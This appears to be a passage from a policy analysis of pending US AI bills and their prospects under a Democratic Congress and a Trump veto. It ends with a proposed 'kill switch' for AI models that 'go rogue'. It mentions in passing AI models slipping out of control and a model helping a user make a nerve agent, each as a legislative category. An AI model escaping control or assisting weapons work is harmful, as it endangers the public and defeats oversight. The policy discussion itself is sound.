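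Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Trahan and Schiff would then have to reintroduce their bills. A Democratic majority makes hearings and committee votes easier to arrange, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him. Any law will therefore probably need Republican support, and only SAFE, of the three bills, has a Republican sponsor.

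MONITOR may be the hardest bill for Trump to sign, because his June order expressly disclaimed compulsory licensing, though his officials have since come close to imposing it in practice. An emergency power has better prospects. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2026, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". That phrase describes a loss of control, which does not include a model following a user's instructions to help make a nerve agent. If the parties compromise on a narrow bill of that kind, its sponsors would have to add weapons assistance to the definition to ensure that the new power covers it.
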